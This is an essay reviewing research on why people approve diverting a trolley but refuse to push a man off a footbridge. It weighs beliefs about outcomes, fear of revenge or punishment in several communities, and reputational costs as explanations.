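People also react to the level a risk reaches. Ryazanov, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Sensitivity to shifts in probability of harm and benefit in moral dilemmas*, asked 1,019 participants whether a man called Harry should carry out a plan that affects people's chances of dying. In half of the versions, the plan is certain to save two people but raises the risk of death for four bystanders by 25 percentage points. That increase adds one expected death wherever it begins. Participants answered on a scale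 from −5 (very confident that he should not carry out the plan) to 5 (very confident that he should). The average answer was 1.55 when the risk rose from 0 to 25 percent and −0.55 when it rose from 75 to 100 percent. In the remaining versions, Harry kills one person for certain to lower the risk to eight others by 25 points, and the starting level of that risk made no significant difference.

In a follow-up with 329 participants, the final risk to the bystanders strongly affected responses, but doubling the size of the increase had no significant effect. People do not ignore the size of the increase altogether, though. In a further study, participants were more favourable to raising a risk from 95 to 100 percent than from 0 to 95 percent.

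Participants thought the man on the footbridge was somewhat more likely to die than the man on the side track, at 86 percent versus 80 percent. The difference amounts to 0.06 expected deaths. It might matter more to someone who particularly dislikes making a death certain, but no one has tested whether such a small difference matters.

Even a slight doubt that the five will die may also be enough to make such a person refuse. Shou and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which the one person was certain to die if sacrificed. Most participants who had initially chosen the sacrifice changed their minds as soon as the chance that the five would otherwise die fell below 100 percent. They evidently preferred some chance of five deaths to one certain death, even when that meant more expected deaths. This could explain much of the refusal in general, but it does less to explain why people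 refuse the push in particular, because participants thought the five were about equally likely to die in both cases.

### Whether disapproval comes first

So far we have assumed that beliefs about the outcome influence judgements, but judgements could also influence those beliefs. Someone who finds pushing repugnant may tell himself that it would not have worked anyway.

Liu, Wojcik and Ditto, in *Moral Coherence Processes and Denial of Moral Complexity*, argue that people often do this because they find it uncomfortable to believe that a wrong act would have the best results. They describe an experiment by Liu and Ditto (2013) in which participants read an essay arguing that the death penalty is inherently right or inherently wrong. Participants who read that it is wrong became more inclined to believe that it fails to prevent crime and leads to the execution of innocent people. Those who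 read that it is right moved in the opposite direction. The essays did not mention the penalty's effects, so the change in moral opinion, or at least something in the moral argument, must have caused the change in factual belief.

Liu and Ditto also found that people who thought it inherently immoral to sacrifice the man on the footbridge considered the push less likely to stop the trolley and expected him to suffer more pain. This is a correlation, so the moral belief may have influenced the expectations, or the other way around.

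Shou and Song tried to rule out self-justification in two ways. Some participants in their second experiment estimated the probabilities before choosing. Others had a third option that would save everyone, such as stalling the gangster until the police arrived, and about nine in ten took it, which left them no reason to defend either of the original options. The estimates were similar in every condition. Shou and colleagues repeated the check with four dilemmas, including the footbridge, and added a condition with an unattractive third option to see whether merely having three options changed the estimates. They again found no significant differences.

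These checks count against the idea that people first choose and then adjust the odds to defend their choice, but not against the explanation that Liu and colleagues propose. Even a participant who takes the option that saves everyone dislikes the thought of pushing a man off a cliff. He dislikes it as soon as he reads about it, whichever question comes first, so his dislike could affect his estimates in every condition.

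The footbridge estimates fit ordinary scepticism about the scenario better than wishful thinking. If people were simply making the facts fit their disapproval, they should also have played down the danger to the five, since that would make refusing seem less harmful. On average they hardly did so, putting the danger at 75 percent for the footbridge and 77 percent for the switch. They mainly doubted that a human body would stop a trolley, which is reasonable, though a person inventing an excuse would probably also pick the most plausible one.

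There is direct evidence that odds also affect choices. In earlier work that Shou and colleagues summarise, Shou and Song lowered the stated probabilities from 100 percent to 80, 50 and 20, and about 80 percent of participants eventually changed their decision. The experimenters set those probabilities, so participants' disapproval cannot have produced them. Beliefs and disapproval therefore seem to influence each other, and adjusting for beliefs can remove too much. If a respondent doubts that the push would work because he finds it repugnant, the adjustment attributes an effect of his repugnance to his beliefs. The reduction in the second experiment by Shou and Song may then overstate how much beliefs explain.

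### Scenarios that people do not believe

A respondent may also distrust the whole story. Körner, Joffe and Deutsch (2019), in *When skeptical, stick with the norm*, criticize typical dilemmas for offering implausibly few options and making implausible claims about the outcome of each. They found that people gave more deontological judgements when a dilemma was less plausible.

They consider two reasons why people might refuse more often when a dilemma is implausible. One is that people weigh costs against benefits and discount a benefit they don't believe in, which is still a way of caring about consequences. The other is something like reactance, the tendency to resist when one feels pressured. A respondent may feel that the experimenter has ruled out every decent option in order to make him approve of a killing, and decline to go along. His refusal then expresses no view about consequences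 and doesn't necessarily reflect an objection to pushing people.

This could contribute to the gap if the footbridge case seems more contrived than the switch case, as it probably does to anyone who asks why a large man would stop a trolley and why five workmen would not hear it coming. Asking respondents for probabilities would only partly detect the problem, because someone who resents the question might report that the push would work and still refuse.

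### The dispute over closed worlds

Respondents who doubt that the push will work are doubting a result that the experimenter stated. In a 2010 article about moral rules and cost-benefit analysis, which means valuing the good and bad effects of each option and choosing the option with the best total, Bennis, Medin and Bartels objected more broadly to researchers' use of the closed-world assumption. Participants bring their own experience, values and goals to a task, so a choice that looks like a mistake under that assumption may be sensible given what the participant has in mind.

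Bazerman and Greene (2010), in *In Favor of Clear Thinking*, replied that Bennis and his co-authors had misrepresented cost-benefit analysis and that their conclusions could be dangerous if people adopted them wholesale. They saw the article's good points as advice on doing the analysis better. A competent analyst can include fairness, precedent, unintended consequences and even moral rules, so he need not limit the analysis so narrowly. They also thought that people who refuse to push let emotion override their underlying preferences, and they cited evidence that patients with damage to emotion-related parts of the brain are much more likely to choose the sacrifice.

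Bennis, Medin and Bartels, in *Perspectives on the Ecology of Decision Modes*, asked how anyone could know that refusing goes against a person's underlying preferences when that person does not think he has made a mistake. They also pointed out that patients with such damage often make disastrous decisions in their own lives, though they can still analyse costs and benefits.

The point about preferences is strong. If a respondent stands by his refusal, calling it contrary to his preferences requires some evidence apart from the refusal. The point about the patients is weaker, as was the argument it answered. People with a certain injury are willing to push and manage their lives badly, but neither fact shows whether they are right about the footbridge.

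Their most useful argument is that the defender of cost-benefit analysis faces a dilemma. If he assumes a closed world, his predictions about people are often wrong. If he opens it and adds whatever considerations fit the answers after seeing them, the analysis could explain any result and so explains very little. Anyone who explains refusal by consequences has the same difficulty, because some unmentioned result can always be found that would make sense of people's answers. The explanation has content only if someone specifies the expected consequences in advance and then checks whether respondents had them in mind.

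Bennis and his co-authors would add that people may never think of some bad consequences. They argue that evolution, culture and personal experience can build the effects of many past decisions into a habit or rule, and that people often can't bring those effects to mind when they try to list them. Like Greene's account of emotional reactions, this is a claim about where a response comes from, so asking people what they expect to happen cannot test it.

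### What better designs control

The simplest remedy is to describe the outcomes more fully. The Psychonomic Society's *When more information leads to greater willingness to sacrifice* describes work by Kusev and colleagues, who thought that earlier texts explained how to save the five workmen but not how to save the one. They added to the text that the only way to save him was not to hit the switch, and that the five would then die. They also had participants choose between sacrificing one workman to save five and sacrificing five to save one. People were more willing to sacrifice the one when they had this information. The wording may also have influenced them in other ways, because it describes doing nothing as "sacrificing" five people. Respondents can also understand a complete description without believing it.

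Experiments can avoid the vagueness of "will" by stating probabilities as numbers. In a second experiment, Shou and colleagues told 138 participants that the outcomes "will" happen and 134 others that they had a "100% chance" of happening. With the numerical wording, approval of the push rose from 36 to 43 percent and approval of the lever from 78 to 82 percent. The numbers made people more willing to accept sacrifices in general, but the gap between the two cases only fell from 43 to 39 percentage points. If the vagueness of "will" were the main source of the gap, the gap should have fallen much further.

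Participants may not have believed the numbers. Shou and colleagues did not ask them for estimates in this experiment, and accept that people who doubted the story might have doubted the "100%" too. Stating a number may also encourage people to think in terms of calculation, which could raise approval without changing any belief. Participants also do not always remember the numbers. In the follow-up study about Harry and the bystanders, only 71 percent correctly recalled both the initial and the final risk immediately after answering.

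Researchers can find out whether respondents accepted the stated outcomes with a belief check, a question about how likely they think each outcome is. They can then adjust for the answers, as Shou and Song recommend, or analyse only the respondents who accepted the outcomes. The second approach is a problem for the footbridge dilemma because only 11 percent were certain that the push would save the five, and they may be unusual in other ways. Adjustment keeps everyone in the analysis, but leaves open whether respondents formed their beliefs before their judgement.

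Another option is to show respondents both cases together. Ryazanov and colleagues, in the 2021 paper on shifts in probability, cite an experiment by Barak-Corren, Tsay, Cushman and Bazerman (2018). In one case the agent drops a person onto the track, and in the other he diverts the trolley. Participants judged the two cases more consistently when they saw them together than separately, probably because seeing both makes people ask whether they could defend treating them differently.

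On reflection, people might therefore not endorse some of the difference between their answers about the lever and the push. But they may also give more similar answers to appear consistent, without having changed their minds. Even when the cases are shown together, a respondent may still think that the lever will work and the push will not, and can then defend giving different answers.

### Varying outcomes and norms separately

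A more ambitious approach is to infer what people care about from their answers to several dilemmas instead of one. Process dissociation, which Bostyn et al. (2021) use to study people's sensitivity to moral principles, compares dilemmas in which harming someone leads to the best outcome with similar ones in which it does not. Researchers can then estimate the tendency to reject harm separately from the tendency to choose the best outcome.

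Let U be the probability that the respondent goes by outcomes, and D the probability that he rejects the harm when he does not go by outcomes. If the harm makes things worse overall, he rejects it whenever he goes by outcomes and sometimes when he does not, so the probability that he rejects it is U + (1 − U)D. If the harm makes things better overall, he rejects it only when he does not go by outcomes, and the probability is (1 − U)D. Subtracting the second probability from the first gives U, and dividing the second by 1 − U gives D.

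In both sets of dilemmas, however, refusing the harm means doing nothing. The CNI model, which Gawronski and Ng review, therefore adds dilemmas in which a moral norm requires action. Its three parameters are sensitivity to consequences (C), sensitivity to norms (N), and a general preference for inaction (I). In one example, a hospital director can give an infected student a medicine that will stop a virus from spreading but kill her. The virus is deadly to children and old people in half the versions and causes stomach cramps in the other half. In two further versions, the director can instead take her out of quarantine, which would save her life but might spread the virus.

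| Version | Probability that the respondent chooses to act |
|---|---|
| Norm forbids acting, benefits exceed costs | C + (1 − C)(1 − N)(1 − I) |
| Norm forbids acting, costs exceed benefits | (1 − C)(1 − N)(1 − I) |
| Norm requires acting, benefits exceed costs | C + (1 − C)N + (1 − C)(1 − N)(1 − I) |
| Norm requires acting, costs exceed benefits | (1 − C)N + (1 − C)(1 − N)(1 − I) |

C is the difference between the first two rows, and also between the last two. It measures how much more often people act when acting is said to do more good than harm. N appears as a difference between the versions in which a norm forbids acting and those in which a norm requires it. Gawronski and Ng report that people's scores on C and N were fairly stable over a month, with correlations of 0.81 and 0.84, while scores on I were much less stable, at 0.41.

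The model improves on asking people whether they would push, because it distinguishes those who object to killing from those who refuse because they always prefer to do nothing. But it separates responses to the stated benefits from responses to everything that goes with the norm, which is not quite the same as separating consequences from norms.

Suppose a respondent refuses to give the student the medicine only because he expects the director to go to prison for it. He will refuse whether the virus kills people or gives them cramps. If he also expects trouble for a director who leaves her to die, he will take her out of quarantine in both of the other versions. His answers follow the norm exactly, so N will be high and C will be low, even though he considered only consequences. If he fears punishment only for acting, he will do nothing in any version, which raises I instead.

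A respondent who doubts the stated outcomes will have a lower C than someone who cares just as much about consequences but believes the text. If he only half believes that the medicine will stop the virus, he has less reason to care whether the virus is deadly, so he will change his answer less often between the versions. Process dissociation has the same weakness, because U also depends on how much people respond to differences in the stated outcomes.

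### Consequences outside the belief checks

Shou and Song's four questions concern only whether the six people live or die. Liu and Ditto also asked about the man's pain. None of these questions covers revenge by his relatives, prosecution, guilt, lost trust or the chance that other people will copy the act. Shou and colleagues tried to keep the law out of participants' minds by asking which option was morally better, reasoning that a word like "permissible" can make people think of legal rules. This wording may have reduced the influence of punishment on the answers, but it does not show how much influence remained. They suggest that the part of the gap that beliefs do not explain may reflect "protected values", which people refuse to trade against other values. That part also includes the effect of any consequences that respondents expected but nobody asked about.

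Indirect consequences such as revenge and imitation would also need to cause fewer deaths than the stated outcomes suggest to make intervening worse than doing nothing. If everything went as the story states, they would need to cause more than four expected deaths. On respondents' average estimates, they would need to cause more than 1.4 for the footbridge and 2.5 for the lever. Even 1.4 is a lot of deaths to expect from one man's relatives, but a respondent who is more doubtful than average about the push would need to expect fewer.

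## Revenge and punishment for the person who acts

To avenge or punish a death, people have to trace it to somebody and hold him responsible. This is easy when a man pushes someone off a footbridge, because his hands were on the victim and he can hardly claim that he didn't notice what he was doing. A bystander who stands still is much harder to blame, because the trolley killed the five, he can say that he froze, and everybody else on the bridge failed to act too. People may therefore punish the push but not the refusal, even though the refusal leads to more deaths.

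Revenge and punishment can explain people's answers only if people expect them and let that expectation influence what they say about an imaginary case. The dilemmas do little to encourage this. *Off the Rails* (Heywood and Reed, 2023) discusses the anthropologist Webb Keane's objection that such dilemmas have a narrow time frame and look only at the individual actor. Revenge comes later and involves whole families, so the dilemmas leave it out for both reasons. Heywood and Reed defend the simplification as deliberate, since the point is often to test whether a person's intuitions are consistent. But the test works only with people who accept the simplification, and at least one group of respondents apparently did not.

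### The Yali and the falling tree

The Yali live mainly by farming in a remote valley in Papua, Indonesia. Sorokowski, Marczak, Misiak and Białek (2020) compared 109 of them with 95 Canadians in Alberta. The Yali are unfamiliar with trolleys and railways, so the researchers described a tree that was about to fall on five people. The participant could push the tree to make it fall on one person instead. An interpreter helped the researchers ask participants whether they would push it.

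Thirty-seven percent of the Yali said they would sacrifice one person, compared with 68 percent of the Canadians. The odds of choosing the sacrifice were 73 percent lower among the Yali, according to Kara-Yakoubian (2021), in *Yali horticulturalists in Papua are less willing to sacrifice one person*. Winking and Koster write that the Yali rarely chose it, but "rarely" is too strong when more than a third did.

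After the experiment, participants explained their answers. The most common explanation was that causing a death is dangerous. If people blame a Yali man for a death, he can expect the dead person's relatives to kill him. The relatives have a duty to kill at least as many people as they lost, so his extended family and even his village are also at risk. The next most common explanation was that people should not interfere with God's decision about who lives and who dies.

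Weighing the risk of revenge would not make the Yali consequentialists. As on the footbridge, revenge would have to take more than four lives for acting to cause more deaths than not acting. That could happen if a feud spread through a village, but the published explanations do not include how many deaths the participants expected. For someone who cares much more about himself and his family than about five people in a story, even a small risk of revenge is enough reason to refuse.

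The religious explanation is harder to classify because it sounds like a rule, but a person might also follow it for fear that God will punish him. Taken literally, it would forbid even pushing the tree onto empty ground, so participants probably meant something narrower.

Białek's comments to Kara-Yakoubian show that the interpretation is uncertain. He first says that universal rules matter far more to the Yali than the direct outcome of an act. Later in the article he says that the researchers have "no idea what was driving the differences", and that refusing could be "a cold calculation" that weighs benefits to others against harm to oneself and one's family. So we cannot tell from the study whether the Yali thought pushing the tree was immoral or just unwise. Participants also gave their reasons only after answering, when they may have been looking for a good justification. It would help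 to know whether those who expected revenge refused more often than those who did not.

Even if the fear was real, the study provides little evidence about the footbridge case. The falling-tree case resembles the switch case, because the participant redirects an existing threat by pushing a tree rather than a person, and the one person's death is a side effect. The results therefore bear on why people prefer doing nothing to acting, but not on whether the Yali would object more strongly to using a person as a means. Revenge for a diverted tree would, if anything, make pulling the lever as dangerous as pushing the man.

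### A Nicaraguan village where most people accept the sacrifice

If a custom of revenge were enough to make people refuse, people in the Nicaraguan village that Winking and Koster studied should refuse too. About 350 Mayangna and Miskito people live there, in the Bosawas Biosphere Reserve, and grow most of their own food. Revenge killings occur among them, though probably less often than among the Yali.

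In the first of two studies, 95 adults heard either a trolley story or a local version with a cattle stampede. In the stampede story, a man can push a gate closed, which sends the cattle away from five men and towards one. Alternatively, he can push a man sitting on a fence into an opening, where his body stops the herd. About thirty people answered each version and said whether they would do it themselves.

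Ninety-four percent would pull the lever, and the same share would close the gate. Seventy-eight percent would push on the footbridge, and 62 percent would push at the fence. All four figures are well above the 42-country survey's averages of 81 percent for the lever and 51 percent for the push. The gap between closing the gate and pushing at the fence was clear, but the gap between pulling the lever and pushing on the footbridge was small enough to be due to chance.

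These answers were not very stable. Among the 47 people interviewed twice, refusals across all four stories rose from 8.5 percent in the first round to 27.7 percent in the second. Winking and Koster accept that this casts doubt on the measure, and they can only speculate about the cause. But even the higher figure is less than half the refusal rate among the Yali.

In the second study, 120 adults judged another man's decision to sacrifice one person for five, on a scale from 1 (very bad) to 5 (very good). One scenario tested for omission bias. A truck is heading for five pedestrians, and a bystander can save them either by staying silent while someone walks into its path or by calling someone into its path. Participants gave an average of 3.51 for staying silent and 3.58 for calling. In a stampede version, the averages were 3.53 and 3.68. Participants rated calling slightly higher in both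 versions, so there was no sign of omission bias. The study had a good chance of detecting a medium-sized bias but could have missed a weak one.

This comparison tests the punishment explanation better than the usual dilemmas do, because the bystander sacrifices the one person in both versions. Witnesses can report a man who calls somebody to his death, while a man who stays silent can say that he never saw the victim. If villagers disliked acts because they attract revenge, they should have rated the call lower than the silence.

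The same participants rated pushing the man off the footbridge almost as highly as pulling the lever (3.64 and 3.70). At the fence, the averages were 3.44 for the push and 3.68 for the gate, but the difference was not statistically significant. So villagers in the first study were less willing to push someone themselves, at least at the fence, while those in the second saw little wrong with another man doing it. We might expect this if pushing has bad consequences for the pusher, such as revenge or guilt. But participants answered yes or no in the first study and used a scale in the second, and the studies took place in different years, so these consequences are only one possible reason.

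Most participants in the second study volunteered comments. Two coders found utilitarian reasoning, such as the remark that one death is better than five, after 40 percent of the 480 ratings. They agreed on deontological reasoning after only 1 percent, although they often disagreed about what belonged in that category. One elderly participant said that a dead man's family will try to kill whoever killed him, "but he still saved the five". Nobody else mentioned revenge. But participants were judging someone else's decision and mostly approved of it, so they had little reason to explain why a person might refuse.

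Some villagers did mention other indirect consequences, but these counted in favour of the sacrifice. One said that burying five people is a lot of work for the community. Another was worried about the children whom five dead men would leave behind, and a third said that the Mayangna are few and cannot afford to lose five. Adding what one knows about real life to a dilemma need not make acting look worse. (Villagers in a later focus group did have a limit. They would not close the gate if the one person on the other side were a woman.)

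The practice of revenge, then, does not by itself predict refusal. Refusal may depend on how often relatives take revenge, how many people they kill, and whether they would accept that the killer was saving five others. Neither study measured any of these.

### Maya and Kogi communities

In a small community, doing nothing may not protect a person from blame. Abarbanell and Hauser (2010) gave moral scenarios to people in a rural Maya community in the highlands of Chiapas, Mexico. Jarrett (2010), in *The remote rural community that thinks letting someone die is as bad*, reports that participants judged harmful omissions to be as bad as harmful acts. They also judged harm caused by direct contact to be no worse than harm caused indirectly, but they judged harm as a means to be worse than harm as a side effect. Maya in a more urban area judged omissions less harshly than acts, as most people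 do.

The rural villagers thought that someone who acts is more of a cause of the harm than someone who lets it happen, but not more blameworthy. Abarbanell and Hauser suspected that this was because of the village's close social ties and the obligations that come with them. If neighbours expect each other to help, a man who lets five of them die may be blamed as much as one who kills. This would fit the punishment explanation, since doing nothing helps a person avoid punishment only where other people are lenient about omissions. But the evidence concerns blame, and nobody established what penalties the villagers expected. As Winking and Koster note, the Maya also rated the sacrifice as equally bad whether it came about by act or omission, whereas the Nicaraguan villagers rated both as equally good. People who treat acts and omissions alike can therefore still differ over whether the sacrifice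 is acceptable.

The Kogi of northern Colombia do not use prison or physical punishment. Instead, offenders carry out what Angarita and Maldonado-Serrano (2025), in *Out-group/in-group personal moral dilemmas in the Kogi worldview*, call works of thought. Guided by an oracle, women weave bags and men use a gourd that holds lime. The researchers asked 40 Kogi adults whether it was morally permissible to push a seated person into the path of a herd of oxen to save five people walking down a slope.

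When everyone in the story was Kogi, 30 of the 40 said that it was. One would expect such a high rate if people with less to fear from punishment are more willing to accept a killing. Angarita and Maldonado-Serrano suggest instead that the Kogi may want to save as many people as possible because they think of themselves as the elder brothers of humanity, responsible for protecting life. Results from one community cannot show which explanation is right.

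Some versions of the dilemma included outsiders. Only 14 participants accepted pushing a Kogi to save five Westerners. The victim's relatives and the community's penalties are the same as when the five are Kogi, so fear of the relatives does not explain the drop by itself. The simpler explanation is that participants cared more about their own people. Another possibility is that the relatives would be more forgiving if five Kogi survived and could speak up for the man who pushed. When the victim was a Westerner and the five were Kogi, 29 participants accepted the push, almost the same number as when all six were Kogi. It therefore made little difference that a Westerner has no relatives in the village to take revenge, though participants may have thought of the Colombian police.

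| Community | Penalties for killing | Scenario | Question | Accepted the sacrifice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yali | Relatives kill the killer, his family or people from his village | Push a falling tree onto one person | Would you do it? | 37% |
| Canadians | Criminal prosecution | Push a falling tree onto one person | Would you do it? | 68% |
| Mayangna and Miskito | Revenge killings occur | Pull the lever or close the gate | Would you do it? | 94% for each |
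| Mayangna and Miskito | Revenge killings occur | Push a man off the footbridge or the fence | Would you do it? | 78% and 62% |
| Kogi | No prison or physical punishment | Push a Kogi to save five Kogi | Is it permissible? | 75% |

Acceptance does not clearly follow the severity of the penalties. The Nicaraguan villagers, who face some risk of revenge, are more willing to act than the Canadians, who do not. Because there are few communities and the questions differ, other differences could easily hide a real effect of revenge.

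### Choosing omissions when someone can punish

DeScioli, Christner and Kurzban (2011) isolated the effect of punishment in *The Omission Strategy* by allowing it in one version of a game and not in another. In their first experiment, with 225 online participants, one person (the owner) had a dollar and another (the taker) could take some of it. The taker had 15 seconds to choose between taking 10 cents and taking 90 cents. If he let the time run out, a computer program gave him 85 cents and left the owner with nothing, so both ended up with less than if he had taken 90 cents. In one version, a third person could then deduct up to 30 cents from the taker, at no cost to himself.

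| | Let the time run out, no punishment possible | Let the time run out, punishment possible |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 28% | 51% |
| Second experiment, with an even split as an extra option | 21% | 49% |

Punishers did treat the omission more leniently. In the first experiment, they deducted 14 cents on average from takers who let the time run out and 21 cents from those who took 90 cents. In a follow-up, takers could get the same 85 cents only by actively choosing it. Few did, whether or not someone could punish them, and punishers deducted more for this choice than for taking 90 cents. Takers in the first experiment therefore let the time run out because it was an omission, not because of how it divided the money.

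It is less clear that takers were trying to protect their earnings. After the average deduction, a taker in the first experiment kept about 71 cents if he let the time run out and 69 if he took the 90 cents, so the omission earned him only about 2 cents more. Participants also expected the difference in punishment to be smaller than it was. They predicted deductions of 21 cents for an omission and 23 for an act, which would have left the taker with 64 and 67 cents. Takers may have had different expectations from participants as a whole, or they may have wanted to avoid condemnation itself, even at a small cost.

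*Is the act-omission distinction strategic?* (2011), a blog post written in response, objects that letting a clock run out looks less intentional than pressing a button, since the taker may have been distracted, confused or unable to decide. Punishers may have been lenient because they were unsure what the taker intended, and takers may have let the clock run out to hide their intentions. If so, the experiment provides little evidence about omissions as such. DeScioli and his co-authors did not check whether punishers saw the two choices as equally intentional.

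I would expect this objection to matter less for a real footbridge, where a bystander who does nothing is just as hard to read.

Someone who doesn't push may have been shocked or too slow. But a survey respondent who refuses to push states his decision outright, so he gains nothing from this ambiguity.

The blog post also mentions studies of vaccination in which people preferred not to vaccinate even though others were more likely to punish them for not vaccinating than for vaccinating. If these findings hold, anticipated punishment cannot explain omission bias in general, though it may still strengthen the bias where people punish acts more than omissions.

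The experiments also count against revenge as the source of the penalty. Punishers rated the omission as less wrong than taking 90 cents, at 4.3 compared with 5.5 on a seven-point scale. Owners, who had lost the money, rated the two almost the same, at 4.4 and 4.6, and participants expected owners to punish both equally. DeScioli and colleagues suggest that victims focus on the outcome rather than how it came about. If bereaved families do the same, each of the five families has as much reason to be angry with a bystander who did nothing as the man's family has to be angry with someone who pushed him. The comparison is loose, because the taker profited from his omission and the bystander gains nothing. But it suggests that a penalty only for acting is more likely to come from onlookers and courts than from relatives.

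If onlookers condemn acts more than omissions because they think acts are worse, then fear of punishment can explain why someone avoids acting, but not the moral judgement on which the punishment rests. *Is the act-omission distinction strategic?* makes much the same point, that even if fear of punishment explained every choice, the bias in third-party judgements would remain. Onlookers at the footbridge risk nothing, so they need some other reason for thinking that the man should not push. They may condemn acts more because acts are easier to prove and therefore more practical to punish. DeScioli and colleagues suggest that condemnation may be strategic too, but they leave this to future research.

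### Killing and failing to rescue in criminal law

Criminal courts are third parties that can imprison people, and in common-law countries they treat killing very differently from failing to rescue. The best-known case of killing one person to save others is R v Dudley and Stephens (1884). After the English yacht Mignonette sank, three men and a seventeen-year-old cabin boy, Richard Parker, drifted in an open boat for almost three weeks with hardly any food or water. Dudley then killed Parker, with Stephens's agreement, and the three men ate his body. A passing ship rescued them four days later. The jury found that the men would probably have died by then if they had not eaten him, but the court held that necessity was no defence to murder. It sentenced Dudley and Stephens to death, and the Crown reduced the sentence to six months in prison.

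Under the common law, failing to rescue a stranger is usually not a crime. The main exceptions are people with a particular duty, such as parents, people who have taken on someone's care, and people who created the danger. Some countries punish those who ignore a stranger in danger, but far less severely than they punish homicide. A bystander on the footbridge who wants to avoid prison should therefore do nothing. The sentence Dudley and Stephens served suggests that he might be punished less severely for pushing than the formal rule implies, but he could hardly count on it.

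There is little evidence that respondents think about legal punishment, let alone that they expect, as Nahmias did, that prosecutors would treat pushing the man more harshly than pulling the lever. The two most common explanations among the Yali concerned revenge and God. None of the comments that Winking and Koster quote from the Nicaraguan village mentions police or courts. But respondents might not admit that they fear punishment, since it is an embarrassing reason to let five people die.

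### Fear of penalties in an anonymous survey

Survey respondents don't face prosecution or revenge from a victim's relatives for their answers. The threat of either can influence them only if they imagine themselves as the agent and consider the penalties they would face. The Yali seem to have done this, which shows that people can bring such fears to a hypothetical case. But the interpreter could hear their answers, and they were saying what they would do themselves. Those fears have much less opportunity to affect answers when a survey asks anonymous respondents what is morally better or what somebody else should do, yet the gap between the lever and the push appears there too, as in the 42-country survey.

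An anonymous survey is also closer to the version of the taking game without a punisher, in which 28 and 21 percent of takers still let the time run out. Some were probably slow or undecided, but others may have felt uncomfortable taking the money with their own hands. DeScioli and Kurzban (2009) argue in *Mysteries of morality* that conscience, through which people regulate their own behaviour, probably depends on different cognitive mechanisms from the condemnation of others. A person's conscience could stop him from pushing even when he expects no penalty, but then he isn't refusing because he expects revenge or punishment.

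Fear of revenge could plausibly explain much of the Yali's reluctance to push the tree. It probably explains little of the refusal to push in anonymous surveys, and any effect there would mostly be on answers about what respondents would do themselves. Researchers could test this more directly by telling some respondents, in both the switch and footbridge cases, that nobody could ever trace the death to the agent, and checking that they believed it. If approval rose equally for the lever and the push, fear of penalties would explain some of the reluctance to act but none of the gap between the cases.

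## What pushing does to a person's reputation

Someone who merely says he would push has nothing to fear from courts or a victim's relatives, but friends, colleagues and potential partners can still react to what he says. If he says he would throw a stranger off a bridge to save five others, they learn something about how he might treat them, and they may prefer to deal with somebody else. Even a survey answer could therefore make people trust him less, if they heard it.

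Reputation can explain why people refuse to push only if observers learn what someone chose, infer something about his character and treat him differently as a result. He must also foresee this treatment and adjust his answer, unless such treatment has shaped people's reactions to pushing over a much longer period, which requires no foresight.

### Trusting someone who would push

In *Inference of trustworthiness from intuitive moral judgments*, Everett, Pizarro and Crockett (2016) reported five studies in which Americans judged people by their answers to a dilemma. In the first, 195 participants read about two people who had supposedly answered the footbridge case. One thought the bystander should push, because saving five lives is better than saving one, and the other thought he should not, because killing is wrong even when it has good consequences. Participants rated the person who opposed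 pushing as more moral and more trustworthy, by slightly more than one standard deviation on each scale.

Participants had no money at stake when they gave ratings, so Everett and his co-authors also used a trust game. An investor receives a small sum, here up to 30 cents, and decides how much of it to send to a trustee. The experimenter multiplies whatever the investor sends, and the trustee then decides how much to return. Sending money pays off only if the trustee is fair, so the amount sent measures trust. Participants always played the investor.

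Other versions changed the dilemma. In one, the bystander flips a switch that drops the man through a trapdoor onto the track. In another, a soldier caught in an enemy trap begs his commander not to leave him to be tortured to death, and the commander can stab him.

| Case | Participants who would refuse | Share of money sent to a refuser | Share sent to someone who would sacrifice |
|---|---|---|---|
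| Footbridge, hypothetical payments | 73% | 63% | 40% |
| Footbridge, real payments | 72% | 59% | 40% |
| Trapdoor | 61% | 67% | 56% |
| Switch | 27% | 53% | 59% |
| Trapped soldier | 25% | 51% | 64% |

In the version with real payments, each participant met only one trustee, so they could not easily guess what the experimenters were comparing. The refuser still received 19 percentage points more, or about half a standard deviation. A repeat with 740 participants found a smaller difference of 0.31 standard deviations. FORRT's *Inference of trustworthiness from intuitive moral judgments*, a page in a public register of replications, lists Bostyn and Roets's independent 2017 replication as successful.

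Participants in these studies learned the person's reason as well as his choice, and "killing people is just wrong" is reassuring to hear from a stranger. But the same design produced no significant difference in the switch case, so the reasons alone cannot account for the distrust. Nobody in the studies judged a person who had actually pushed someone. He would presumably lose more trust than someone who only answered a question, though the five people he saved could vouch for him.

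### Why the lever costs less trust

A consequence can explain the gap between the lever and the push only if it differs between them, and trust does. In the study with 740 participants, half read about the footbridge and half about the switch. Seventy percent of the footbridge group would rather have played the game with the person who would not push, while 64 percent of the switch group preferred the person who would pull the lever.

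Everett and colleagues attribute this to the difference between using a person as a means and harming him as a side effect. Someone who would use a stranger's body to stop a trolley might also use his friends when it suited him. The trapdoor case partly supports this explanation, because the penalty remains when the bystander never touches the man. It is only about half as large, though, at 11 points compared with 23 for the push in the version with hypothetical payments. The samples were different, but bodily force probably adds to the penalty.

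Everett and his co-authors also draw on a proposal by Baumard and Sheskin about fairness between potential partners. All six workmen in the switch case are on the tracks, and only chance has sent the trolley towards the five, so none of them has a better claim to safety. The man on the footbridge was already safe. Pushing him takes that safety away, and a person who respects what others have makes a good partner.

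The soldier case fits this too. In a second version, with 454 participants, the soldier pleaded either to die or to live. In both cases, participants gave more money to people whose answer matched his plea, so observers do not simply reward people for following a rule against killing. They seem to want a partner who would respect their own wishes if they were the one in the trap.

### Neglecting a relative to help strangers

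Consequentialists could also be unattractive as friends because they give strangers the same weight as relatives. In four studies with a total of 2,086 participants, Everett and colleagues (2018) separated this impartiality from the willingness to commit instrumental harm.

One study used choices that harmed no one. One woman, Janet, could spend the weekend cheering up her lonely mother or rebuilding houses for flooded families. Another woman, Susan, could spend a $2,000 prize on repairing her grandson's car or on mosquito nets for poor families abroad. Each participant read about one of the women and the option she had chosen. The table shows participants' average ratings on scales from 1 to 7.

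| Rating | Helped her relative | Helped more strangers |
|---|---|---|
| Moral | 5.91 | 5.93 |
| Trustworthy | 6.02 | 5.60 |
| Loyal | 6.55 | 4.64 |
| Suitable as a friend | 6.10 | 5.05 |
| Suitable as a spouse | 6.09 | 4.90 |
| Suitable as a boss | 5.33 | 5.33 |
| Suitable as a political leader | 4.53 | 5.13 |

Participants thought that helping more strangers was just as moral and made a woman a better leader, but they wouldn't want to marry her. In the sacrificial dilemmas, by contrast, participants rated people who rejected the harm as more moral and trustworthy, gave them more money, and preferred them for a range of social roles.

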